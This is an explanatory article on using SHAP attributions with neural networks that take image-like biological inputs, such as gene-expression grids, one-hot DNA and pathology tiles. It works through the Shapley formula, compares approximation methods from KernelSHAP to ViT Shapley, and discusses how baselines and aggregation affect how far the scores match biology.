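# SHAP attributions on image-like biological inputs, and how far they match known biology

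## What SHAP measures and what an image-like biological input is

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model by giving every input feature a number, called its attribution. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and a background prediction, which is the model's output when it has no information about the features. A feature can be the expression level of a gene, a base in a stretch of DNA or a pixel in a photograph. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six earlier explanation methods produce additive scores of the same form, and presented SHAP as a common standard for them.

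Biologists apply SHAP to neural networks, among other models, and many of those networks use designs from image recognition. Some take real pictures, such as microscope slides and medical scans. Others take data from a table or sequence that a researcher has arranged in a grid to suit an image network. "Image-like input" here means either kind. If a network can tell diseased tissue from healthy tissue, the genes or pixels with high SHAP scores may be leads about the disease, depending on how well the scores match biology that people can check by other means.

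### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on the Shapley value. According to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and it became a central concept in the theory of cooperative games, where players earn something together and the question is how much each of them is worth. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If players enter a room one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the change in what the group in the room can earn when that player arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

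In SHAP the players are the features and the earnings are the model's output. The value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ ranges over every subset of $F$ that excludes $i$, including the empty set. The term $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their real values and the rest are absent. Because the network needs a value for every feature, background data supply stand-in values for the absent ones, and a different background can change every score. A background that consists of a single reference input is called a baseline. The square bracket is the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random ordering of all features, the features before $i$ are exactly those in $S$.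 There are $|S|!$ ways to order the features before $i$, $(|F|-|S|-1)!$ ways to order those after it, and $|F|!$ orderings in all.

SHAP values can be computed by hand for a small model such as $f = 2a + bc$, with the input $a = b = c = 1$ and a baseline of all zeros. The prediction is 3 and the baseline prediction is 0, so SHAP divides a difference of 3 among the three features. The features can be added in six orders.

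| Order of arrival | $a$ adds | $b$ adds | $c$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $a, c, b$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $b, a, c$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $b, c, a$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $c, a, b$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $c, b, a$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The formula gives the same answer. The groups that could come before $b$ are the empty group (weight 1/3), $a$ alone (1/6), $c$ alone (1/6) and both (1/3). Adding $b$ adds 1 to the output if $c$ is already present and changes nothing otherwise, so its value is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5.

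Simpler methods do worse on this example. Removing one feature at a time from the full input lowers the output by 2, 1 and 1, a total of 4, when there is only 3 to explain. Adding one feature at a time to the baseline gives 2, 0 and 0, so $b$ and $c$ appear to contribute nothing. The Shapley values sum to exactly 3. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. Work on SHAP also calls it additivity, but game theorists use that word for a separate axiom: a player's value in two games combined is the sum of the player's values in each. Shapley values alone do not show whether a feature acts by itself or only with another. If $b$ and $c$ were two genes whose products work only as a pair, each would score 0.5, the same as a gene that added 0.5 by itself.

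A SHAP value has a sign and belongs to one output of the model. In a classifier, a positive value means the feature raised the score for a class, and a negative value means it lowered it. A network that chooses among 47 tissue types therefore yields 47 SHAP values for every gene in every sample. A feature can have a high SHAP value because it is empty. *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, a tutorial on handwritten digits, shows that the blank middle of a zero counts towards the prediction "zero". A gene's low expression can likewise count towards a tissue type.

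Three features form eight groups, so exact Shapley values require computing $v$ eight times. A modest grid of 138 by 138 cells has 19,044 features, which form $2^{19044}$ groups. Exact values can't be computed for inputs of that size, so the software returns an approximation.

### Five kinds of grid

A convolutional neural network, the classic design for images, slides a small window across the grid and multiplies the values inside it by learned weights, using the same weights at every position. Each result depends on a few adjacent cells, and later layers combine the results into patterns that cover larger areas. In a photograph, the first layers respond to edges, and later ones respond to parts of objects and then whole objects.

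The layout of the grid therefore matters to a convolutional network, because moving a gene changes which other genes share a window with it. Older methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, are unaffected by the order of the columns in a table. The camera determines the layout of a photograph, but for most other biological data a researcher has to choose one.

| Input | What one cell holds | Are neighbouring cells related? |
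|---|---|---|
| Expression folded into a square | The expression of one gene | Only by their places in the gene list |
| Expression arranged by similarity | The expression of one gene, or the mean of several | Yes: similar expression across samples |
| One-hot DNA | 1 if the base at this position is the row's letter, otherwise 0 | Along the sequence, yes; between rows, no |
| Chromatin marks by position | The signal of one mark in one stretch of genome | Along the genome, yes; between rows, not by position |
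| Microscopy, pathology, scans | Brightness or colour at one point | Yes: adjacent in space |

The crudest way to turn gene expression into a grid is to fold the list of genes into rows. Yap, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying explainability of a deep learning tissue classifier trained on RNA-seq data*, did this with 18,884 genes from a public collection of human tissue samples. They added zeros until the list had 19,044 entries, reshaped it into a 138 by 138 square, and trained a network with 3 by 3 windows. Horizontal neighbours in the square are genes that happen to be consecutive in the list, while vertical neighbours are 138 places apart. The 160 added cells hold the same value in every sample, so they cannot contribute anything.

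The network still achieved an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 96.1% on samples that it had not seen in training. The fully connected layers after the convolutional ones can combine signals from anywhere in the square, and different tissues have very different expression, so high accuracy is not evidence that the arrangement of a grid means anything. One advantage of the folded square for interpretation is that every score belongs to exactly one gene.

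*DeepInsight* (Sharma, Vans and colleagues, 2019) aims to put genes with similar expression in neighbouring pixels. It describes each gene by its expression across all the training samples, then uses t-SNE or kernel principal component analysis to reduce those many dimensions to two, so that each gene becomes a point on a plane. The method then finds the smallest rectangle that encloses the points, rotates it upright and divides it into pixels. Each gene has the same position in every sample's image, and only the brightness differs between samples.

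When several genes land on the same pixel, the pixel holds their average. Such sharing is not rare. For one cancer dataset, Sharma and colleagues put 60,483 genes on a 200 by 200 grid, which has 40,000 pixels. Sharing limits what SHAP can show, because the network receives only the average. A pixel's score therefore belongs to the whole group of genes and cannot be traced to individual genes from the network's behaviour.

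*Converting tabular data into images for deep learning with convolutional neural networks* (Zhu, Brettin and colleagues, 2021) introduced IGTD (Image Generator for Tabular Data), which avoids shared pixels by giving each gene its own. The algorithm ranks all pairs of genes by the distance between their expression values, and all pairs of pixels by the distance between their positions. It then swaps genes between pixels, keeping swaps that bring the two rankings closer together. The researchers used it to arrange the 2,500 genes that varied most across 882 cancer cell lines in a 50 by 50 square with no blank pixels, whereas DeepInsight images usually contain a lot of empty space.

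Both methods place genes near each other when they are similar in these samples. Neighbouring genes need not lie close together on a chromosome or take part in the same process, although genes in one pathway often do vary together. A bright patch in a SHAP map of such a picture is a group of genes with similar expression, and calling it a pathway requires further evidence. *Advances in AI and machine learning for predictive medicine* (Sharma, Lysenko and colleagues, 2024), a review by several of DeepInsight's developers, still lists the biological relevance of these pictures among the open problems.

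DNA does not need to be arranged in this way because its bases already have an order. It is usually one-hot encoded as a grid with four rows, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, and one column per base. Each column has a 1 in the row of the base that is present and 0 in the other three. This makes every base equally different from every other, as *DeepCLIP*, a study of protein–RNA binding, points out for the equivalent encoding of RNA. The order of the rows is arbitrary, so a window on DNA spans all four rows and moves only along the sequence. The network in *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* takes 1,000 bases and has first-layer windows nine bases wide, each of which fits in 992 positions along the sequence. Many of the short patterns, or motifs, that regulatory proteins bind to are about nine bases long, so a single window can act as a motif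 detector.

Newer models take much longer inputs. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) introduced AlphaGenome, which takes a million bases and predicts thousands of measurements along them. Its input is a grid of four million cells, four for each base.

Data on chromatin, the packaging of DNA and proteins in the cell nucleus, can also be arranged as a grid. Cells attach chemical marks to histones, the proteins around which DNA winds, and laboratories can measure the strength of each mark along the genome. With a row for each mark and a column for each stretch of genome, these measurements have the shape of an image. *Virtual Gene Concept and a Corresponding Pragmatic Research Program* lists a model by Singh and colleagues that predicts gene expression from histone marks better than traditional machine learning did. Other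 models combine chromatin data with the DNA sequence. A score on this grid means something different from a score on DNA, because a mark is a measured state of the cell and can be a consequence of gene activity as well as a cause of it.

Other inputs are images in the ordinary sense. *xDEEP-MSI*, for example, uses SHAP on small tiles from slides of colorectal tumours, in a system that predicts microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Neighbouring pixels in a tile are truly adjacent in the tissue, but a single pixel means very little, and a biologist can't look it up in a database as they could a gene. An expert has to interpret the SHAP map by the shapes it seems to highlight, such as a gland or a cluster of immune cells.

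### What a high score may support

Suppose that a gene, a base or a patch of tissue has a high SHAP value. A reader may take this as support for any of three claims:

- Use: the model's prediction depended on this feature.
- Association: in the data, the feature goes together with the label, such as a diagnosis or a tissue type.
- Cause: changing the feature in a living system would change the biological outcome.

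The Shapley formula directly measures only how the model uses its input. It depends on the model's outputs and, through $v$, the background data, but not on the true labels or any experiment. Even an untrained network with random weights has SHAP values, and they add up in the same way. So do those of a network that makes a wrong prediction. In the tutorial on digits, a weak network misclassified a handwritten zero as a five by a margin of barely 1%, and SHAP still produced an attribution map for "five".

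The score that SHAP software computes is an approximation, so it doesn't settle even whether the model uses a given feature. Reynolds and Pan (2025) write in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* that it is still uncertain whether attribution methods can reliably identify the genetic variants that drive a model's predictions.

Showing that a feature the network uses is also associated with the label requires evidence about the data. If a network predicts well on new samples, the features it uses must together carry information about the label, but each feature need not do so separately. Networks also commonly ignore features that are associated with the label. For example, when two genes always rise and fall together, a network can use one and ignore the other, even though both are equally good markers.

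The hardest inference to justify from SHAP is that a gene causes the outcome being predicted. A gene that is active only in the thyroid is an excellent marker of thyroid tissue, yet switching it on in a heart cell would hardly turn that cell into thyroid. The same problem is less obvious in disease studies. Karim, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular Classification and Interpretation of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, turned gene expression from postmortem nervous tissue into DeepInsight images, trained a network to separate patients from controls, and used SHAP to find the pixels that mattered most. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys motor neurons, so a patient's tissue contains a different mix of cells. Genes that are active mainly in motor neurons will then appear less active in the sample as a whole, even if every surviving neuron expresses them normally. A network could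 use such genes to classify patients very well because they are associated with the disease, but raising their expression might do nothing for a patient. Karim and colleagues give this warning about their own top genes.

A test of an attribution can measure its faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness is agreement with what the model actually uses, and plausibility is agreement with what experts already believe about the biology. If a network has learned to recognise a disease from a label that one hospital prints on its scans, a map that highlights the label is faithful but implausible, and it exposes a fault in the network. A map that highlighted the diseased organ instead would look more plausible to a radiologist but would misrepresent what the network uses.

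Lundberg and Lee could fairly compare SHAP with human judgement of what a model used because their volunteers knew the whole model. They told the volunteers the complete rule behind a toy sickness score: 5 points for either fever or cough alone, 2 points for both together, and 0 for neither. They then asked how much each symptom had contributed to a score of 2. The Shapley answer is 1 point each, and the volunteers' answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival methods.

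Nobody knows a network of 18,884 genes in that way. To judge whether SHAP had picked "plausible" features in their network, Yap and colleagues used differential expression analysis, a statistical test of which genes differ in activity between tissues. The test uses the expression data but not the network. It can show that a high-scoring gene is associated with a tissue, but two networks that relied on quite different sets of differentially expressed genes would both pass.

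## How SHAP values are computed on a grid of pixels

Exact Shapley values take too much computation even for a modest grid such as the folded square of 19,044 cells, so every practical method approximates them. KernelSHAP and the Partition explainer group pixels into fewer features and test some of the subsets. DeepSHAP and GradientExplainer save time by using the network's internal structure. FastSHAP and ViT Shapley train a second network to estimate the values. These methods make different assumptions and can give different SHAP values for the same prediction.

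### KernelSHAP on superpixels

KernelSHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. On images it usually scores superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that each count as one feature. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the image into $M$ superpixels, for example a 14 by 14 grid of squares.
2. Draw a random on-off pattern. Superpixels that are "on" keep their real values, and background values replace the rest.
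3. Run the network on this altered image and record the output.
4. Repeat many times, then fit a linear model that predicts the output from the pattern. The coefficient of each superpixel is its SHAP value.

The fit gives some patterns more weight than others. A pattern with $k$ of the $M$ superpixels on has the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes every pattern. The weight is infinite when all superpixels are on or all are off, so the linear model must match the outputs for those two patterns. KernelSHAP scores therefore always add up to the difference between these outputs, even if the software samples few patterns.

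In the earlier example, $f = 2a + bc$ with a baseline of zeros, the other six patterns all have a weight of 1/3. A linear model with the Shapley values 2, 0.5 and 0.5 as its coefficients is off by 0.5 on four of these patterns. For example, it predicts 0.5 when only $b$ is on, but the true output is 0. No other coefficients that sum to 3 give a smaller squared error. Even exact Shapley values therefore do not reliably predict a network's output when particular features are missing.

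With 196 superpixels, the weights favour nearly empty and nearly complete images. If the software draws patterns in proportion to their weight, it will draw about 49 patterns with one superpixel on for every pattern with 98 on.

Merging pixels makes the problem smaller, but 196 superpixels still have about $10^{59}$ subsets. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 network runs per image before its estimates stabilized. Even with the software's default settings, which use far fewer runs, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, needed 7.6 to 18 hours to explain 1,000 photographs, and they described the resulting maps as noisy. Because KernelSHAP samples subsets at random, repeating the calculation on the same image gives somewhat different scores.

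KernelSHAP's main assumption is that absent features are independent of present ones, since the software fills the gaps without regard to what remains visible. Neighbouring patches of tissue, however, are strongly dependent on each other. Many of the altered images are therefore off-manifold, meaning that they are of a kind that does not occur in real data, and researchers disagree about what a network's response to them means.

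When the gene list is folded into a square grid, a 6 by 6 superpixel holds 36 genes from six separate stretches of the list, and KernelSHAP gives the whole block only one score. Scoring each gene separately would require a regression with 19,044 coefficients. Fitting it would take at least about that many runs of the network per sample, unless the analyst added an assumption, such as that most genes score zero.

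### The Partition explainer

The Partition explainer also merges pixels, but it goes on to divide the groups. It computes Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to groups within groups. In an image the groups are regions. The software first splits the picture into two halves, $A$ and $B$, and gives $A$ the score

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A \cup B) - v(B)\bigr]$$

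The score for region $A$ is the effect of revealing $A$, averaged over the cases where $B$ is hidden and where $B$ is visible. The software then splits $A$ in two and divides its score between the parts in the same way, again with $B$ both hidden and visible. It does the same for $B$ and continues down the tree of regions.

According to the SHAP library's documentation, the number of model runs needed for exact values grows with the square of the number of features if the tree is balanced. Each further level doubles both the number of regions and the number of combinations of hidden and visible surroundings in which the software has to test each region. For 19,044 pixels the square is about 363 million, so in practice the software stops early. A limit of 1,000 runs, spread evenly over the tree, reaches about 32 regions, each of which would cover about 600 genes on the folded grid. According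 to an older documentation page, SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a limit on runs often leaves credit assigned to whole regions. The page describes this as acceptable in pictures, where a contiguous area can be meaningful, and often undesirable in tables.

The main assumption is that the tree groups features sensibly. Different trees can give different attributions for the same network and input. For example, if $f = abc$ and all three inputs change from 0 to 1, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. A tree that first separates $c$ from $a$ and $b$ gives 1/2 to $c$ and 1/4 to each of the others, while one that first separates $a$ gives the 1/2 to $a$.

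For images, the software often builds a tree of regions by splitting along straight horizontal and vertical lines. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) shows that these trees violate consistency properties that a hierarchy of regions should have, as do trees from SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) instead build the tree from the content of each image.

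A user can also supply a tree, which for gene expression can group genes by how strongly they vary together, wherever they lie on the grid. The software tests a tightly correlated group as a whole before separating its members, so the network's output for the separated members affects how credit is divided within the group but not the group's total score.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP is much faster than methods that test subsets of pixels because it works with the values inside the network instead. It adapts DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values on the input with those on a baseline. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT.

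The software runs the network on the input and on the baseline and records how much every internal value differs between the two runs. It then works backwards from the output and assigns each connection a multiplier, which is the contribution per unit of difference. In a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear unit with one input, the rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. To get a pixel's score, the software multiplies together the multipliers along each path from the pixel to the output, adds the products, and multiplies the total by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

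A network with a single unit can show where this departs from exact Shapley values. The unit $f = \max(0,\ 2a + b - 1)$ outputs 0 until $2a + b$ passes 1, like the rectified linear units in most image networks. The prediction is 2 at $a = b = 1$ and 0 at the baseline, $a = b = 0$.

To compute the exact values, we add the features one at a time and average each feature's contribution over both orders. If $a$ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $b$ then raises it to 2. If $b$ is added first, the sum only reaches the threshold, so the output stays at 0, and $a$ then raises it to 2. This gives 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

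The rescale rule uses only the start and end values. The sum inside the unit rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while the output rises by 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. The score of $a$ is its weight of 2 times 2/3, or 1.33, and the score of $b$ is 0.67.

Integrated gradients, the method behind GradientExplainer, raises both inputs together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradient along the way. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each input. Here it is zero for the first third of the path, where the unit outputs zero, and then 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The averages are again 1.33 and 0.67.

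| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Gradient at the input only | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Checking the sum rules out the last method, whose scores add up to 1 more than they should. The check cannot distinguish the other two methods from the exact values, because scores can have the correct sum without being the Shapley values.

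The error can be larger for a network that computes the smaller of two inputs, an example Shrikumar and colleagues discuss. Suppose that two proteins bind one to one, so that the scarcer one limits the amount of the complex, and that their amounts are 2 and 1. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 each, since neither protein forms any complex alone. If the network is built in the usual way from a rectified linear unit, the rescale rule gives 0 to the abundant protein and 1 to the scarce one. A biologist reading those scores would conclude that the network's output did not depend on the abundant protein.

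Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats inputs that raise a unit's value separately from inputs that lower it. It gives the two proteins the correct 0.5 each. It doesn't change the result in the threshold example, where both inputs act in the same direction.

DeepSHAP's main assumptions are that the input features are independent and that each nonlinear unit behaves like a straight line between its baseline value and its actual value. It needs one backward pass through the network per baseline. In the speed test by Jethani and colleagues, DeepSHAP explained 1,000 photographs in 5 to 6 minutes.

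The original version of DeepSHAP used one baseline, the average of all the background inputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, showed that the correct procedure for nonlinear models is to compute the scores against each background input separately and then average them. For example, if $f = bc$, the input is $b = c = 1$, and the background inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), each feature scores 0.5 against the first and 0 against the second, for an average of 0.25. The single average baseline, (0.5, 0.5), gives each feature 0.375.

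Chen and colleagues call their version G-DeepSHAP (Generalized DeepSHAP). It can also pass scores through a chain of different models, such as an image network whose output goes into a set of decision trees. They tested it on such a chain, which recognised handwritten zeros with 99.8% accuracy, and found it about ten times faster than methods that treat the model as a black box. They then hid the 10% of pixels with the highest scores and measured how far the prediction fell, and did the reverse for the most negative pixels. The pixels selected using G-DeepSHAP changed the prediction more than those selected using KernelSHAP or LIME (a related method with cruder weights), and about as much as those selected using IME (a slower method that estimates Shapley values by sampling). The comparison used only five images at a time and was repeated 20 times.

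Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased, so more computing time doesn't bring its scores closer to the true Shapley values. It can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. They suggest using it for debugging and for finding leads to study more closely, and recommend slower methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions.

### GradientExplainer

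GradientExplainer computes expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced as an extension of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients needs a single baseline, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations to follow the path from it. Expected gradients draws the baselines and the points on the path at random:

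$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a random background input and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The software blends $x'$ with the input being explained in the proportion set by $\alpha$, computes the gradient at the blend, multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs, and averages the results over many draws. Each draw requires one backward pass. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for their maps of small photographs.

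The scores have the correct sum only on average. In the threshold example, a single draw gives scores of 2 and 1 if $\alpha$ is above 1/3, and 0 and 0 otherwise, so they sum to either 3 or 0. For this method, a wrong sum is a sign that the software has drawn too few samples. With enough draws, the scores converge to 1.33 and 0.67, which still differ from the exact values.

That remaining difference arises because raising all features together along a path is not the same as switching them on one by one. According to SHAP's documentation, integrated gradients extends Shapley values to games with infinitely many players, and its values differ slightly from SHAP values. The method also requires a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision trees. Captum's *GradientShap*, a similar tool from another library, also adds random noise to the input. Its documentation lists two assumptions: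 the features are independent, and their effects add up.

### FastSHAP and ViT Shapley

The methods above repeat their computation for each image. FastSHAP instead trains a second network, the explainer, which takes any image and outputs a score for every superpixel in one pass. Training it doesn't require correct Shapley values for any image. For each of many training images, the software draws an on-off pattern of superpixels and penalises the explainer when the scores of the visible ones don't add up to the change in the original network's output. This is KernelSHAP's regression, solved for many images together.

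Jethani and colleagues first train a surrogate, a copy of the original network, to reproduce the original's predictions from partly hidden images. The surrogate computes $v(S)$ in a single run, without averaging over background samples. They timed the methods on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger ones (Imagenette), using 14 by 14 superpixels for FastSHAP and KernelSHAP.

| Minutes | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
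|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 images | 454 | 1,090 |
| DeepSHAP, 1,000 images | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Integrated gradients, 1,000 images | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| FastSHAP, 1,000 images | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| FastSHAP, training | 694 | 146 |

At these rates, and counting training time, FastSHAP becomes faster overall than KernelSHAP after about 1,500 images from CIFAR-10 or 135 from Imagenette. It becomes faster than DeepSHAP only after roughly 130,000 images from CIFAR-10 or 25,000 from Imagenette, so speed alone is a weak reason to use it on a modest biological dataset.

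Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for photographs of this size, so Jethani and colleagues checked FastSHAP's accuracy on tables with 12 to 96 features. On three of those tables, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to match FastSHAP's accuracy. For images, they had to rely on tests that hide or reveal high-scoring areas. Hiding FastSHAP's top areas reduced the network's accuracy more than hiding any rival's, but a version of KernelSHAP that used the surrogate was better at choosing which areas to reveal. FastSHAP can apply a correction that makes its scores add up exactly, but they left it out for images.

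ViT Shapley applies the same idea to vision transformers. These networks cut a picture into patches, usually 196, and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all the patches at every layer. The software can therefore remove a patch by blocking attention to it, instead of filling it with stand-in values.

Covert and colleagues proved a limit on the explainer's average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \hat{\phi} - \phi \bigr\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}$$

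The left side is the average distance between the estimated and exact scores. $H_{d-1}$ is the sum $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{d-1}$, which is about 5.9 for 196 patches. $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's training loss, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would have, which is the lowest possible. The error goes to zero as $\mathcal{L}$ approaches $\mathcal{L}^*$. But $\mathcal{L}^*$ is generally above zero, because even exact Shapley values miss some of the outputs, and nobody knows its value for a real network. The bound also applies only to an average over images, so it doesn't give an error bar for a particular scan's map. In a direct comparison, ViT Shapley was about as accurate as KernelSHAP using 120,000 network runs per image.

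One test set consisted of X-rays of bones and joints, which the network classified as normal or abnormal. Covert and colleagues removed patches from the abnormal images in order of score and averaged the predicted probability of abnormality over the whole removal. The average was 0.31 for ViT Shapley, 0.54 for the best of ten rival methods and 0.85 for a random order. Testing on the same adjusted network that had trained the explainer probably favoured ViT Shapley.

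Both methods assume that the explainer works as well on new images as on its training images, and that the adjusted network behaves like the original. The surrogate also changes what a score means, because it learns to predict missing features from visible ones. If two genes always vary together and the original network uses only the first, the surrogate can predict the first from the second, so the second also gets a score. Chen and colleagues therefore prefer to fill in absent features independently, so that the scores reflect the features the model's calculation depends on.

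### Stand-ins for absent features

Apart from blocked attention, every way of making a feature absent puts another value in its place. Each choice has its own consequences.

| Stand-in | What the network receives | Consequence for the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A silent gene or a black pixel | Cells that are already zero score zero |
| Mean | The average value of that cell | The average may resemble no real sample |
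| Blur | Broad areas of colour without detail | Scores reflect fine texture and edges |
| Real samples | Another sample's values | Scores depend on which samples the analyst picks |
| Shuffled DNA | The same bases in another order | Scores reflect the order, not the overall composition |

In raw expression data, zero represents a silent gene, which is a real biological state. If the analyst has standardised each gene to a mean of zero, zero represents average expression.

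A feature that equals its baseline gets a score of zero, because replacing it changes nothing. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that classifies photographs. Dark pixels got very little credit against an all-black baseline, even where they formed an important part of the object, but a good deal against a baseline of 1,000 random training images. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) likewise concludes that a constant baseline usually biases the scores of an image classifier, and recommends averaging over several baselines. In expression data, a baseline of zero would hide every case in which a network recognises a tissue because a gene is silent.

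For example, moving the baseline from (0,0,0) to (0,1,0) for the earlier function $f = 2a + bc$ at (1,1,1) changes the contributions of $a$, $b$ and $c$ from 2, 0.5 and 0.5 to 2, 0 and 1. Both sets sum to 3, so the change can't be detected from the totals. If $b$ is a gene that is active in healthy tissue, using healthy tissue as the baseline reduces its contribution to zero and adds its share to $c$, although the network's output still depends on both.

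For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues either used the background frequencies of the four letters as the reference input or averaged the results over several shuffled copies of each sequence. Background frequencies give each position fractional values, such as 0.3 for A and 0.2 for C, which no real sequence contains. A shuffled copy is a valid sequence with the same number of each letter, and shuffling usually breaks up the motifs. Later methods add corrections specific to DNA.

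Covert and colleagues removed random patches from images in several ways and measured how much the predictions of vision transformers changed. With most methods, the predictions changed little when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. With more missing, networks that had no further training gave increasingly different predictions, whether the researchers replaced the patches with zeros, replaced them with random patches or blocked attention to them. Extra training on incomplete images largely solved the problem, and zeros then worked as well as blocked attention. The Shapley formula gives equal total weight to every subset size, so about three quarters of the weight falls on images with more than a quarter of the patches missing. SHAP values for a network without the extra training therefore depend mostly on images for which its predictions are least reliable.

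The choice of background samples also determines which comparison the scores describe. In *XOmiVAE*, Withnell, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used DeepSHAP on a network that classifies 33 types of tumour from the expression of 58,043 genes. The network does not take images, but the same choice arises for networks that do. The researchers explained its predictions of breast cancer twice, first against random training samples and then against normal breast tissue. Only 25 of the top 50 genes were the same. Against random samples, the top gene was SCGB2A2, which is highly specific to breast tissue. Such a gene helps to tell breast cancer from a kidney tumour, but may be of little use for telling it from healthy breast tissue.

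Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model that uses health records to predict death within 15 years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer counted, age counted less and physical activity counted more. They recommend clustering the background samples by traits such as age and sex and using the person's own cluster, which also keeps the altered inputs closer to real ones. However, if a network relies on which hospital a sample came from, a background from the same hospital will hide that fault.

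The number of background samples also affects how consistent the scores are. Chen and colleagues got consistent scores with 1,000 samples in their tests. SHAP's *Front Page DeepExplainer MNIST Example*, which many users will take as a template, uses 100 randomly selected training images as the background.

### From pixel scores to genes

SHAP produces a signed score for every pixel, sample and class, while biologists usually want a single ranked list. Averaging the signed scores can hide important genes. A gene that scores +0.4 in half the samples and −0.4 in the other half averages 0, so it ranks below a gene that scores +0.2 in every sample. Withnell and colleagues therefore average the absolute values over all samples with the same label. In this example, the averages become 0.4 and 0.2, which reverses the order.

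Absolute values also have drawbacks. Their averages no longer sum to the difference between the model's average output and its baseline, and they don't show whether high expression counts for or against the class. Random errors no longer cancel out either. If a gene has no effect on the network's output but KernelSHAP's sampling noise gives it small scores of either sign, its signed average shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows, but its average absolute value does not.

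A network's last step usually converts its raw class scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A gene that lowers the raw score for kidney cancer therefore raises the probability of every other cancer, and would receive a positive SHAP value if we explained the probability of breast cancer. Withnell and colleagues avoid this by explaining the raw scores.

Adding up each gene's ranks across all 33 tumour types produced a single list. Retraining the network on the 20 genes with the best totals gave an accuracy of 87%, compared with 56% for 20 random genes and 97% for all genes. The list clearly carries information about tumour types, although a retrained network may use the genes differently from the original one. Adding ranks favours genes that matter a little for every tumour type, so a gene that ranks first for one type and near the middle for the other 32 ends up near the middle of the list.

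All these averages require a pixel to represent the same thing in every sample, as it does in gene grids, where each gene has a fixed position. In images of microscope slides, the same position can hold a gland in one image and empty glass in the next, so analysts have to compare SHAP maps by the structures they cover.

The next step is to translate pixels back into features. On the folded square, the gene in row $r$ and column $c$ is number $138r + c$ in the list, counting from zero. The score for a DNA base is the sum over the four cells in its column, because two of them change when the baseline has a different letter. A pixel in a colour image has three values, and Chen and colleagues add up their absolute scores for display.

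Resizing the grid can break the correspondence between pixels and genes. Many ready-made image networks are built for images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the software stretches a 138 by 138 grid to that size by interpolation, many of the new pixels blend values from neighbouring genes.

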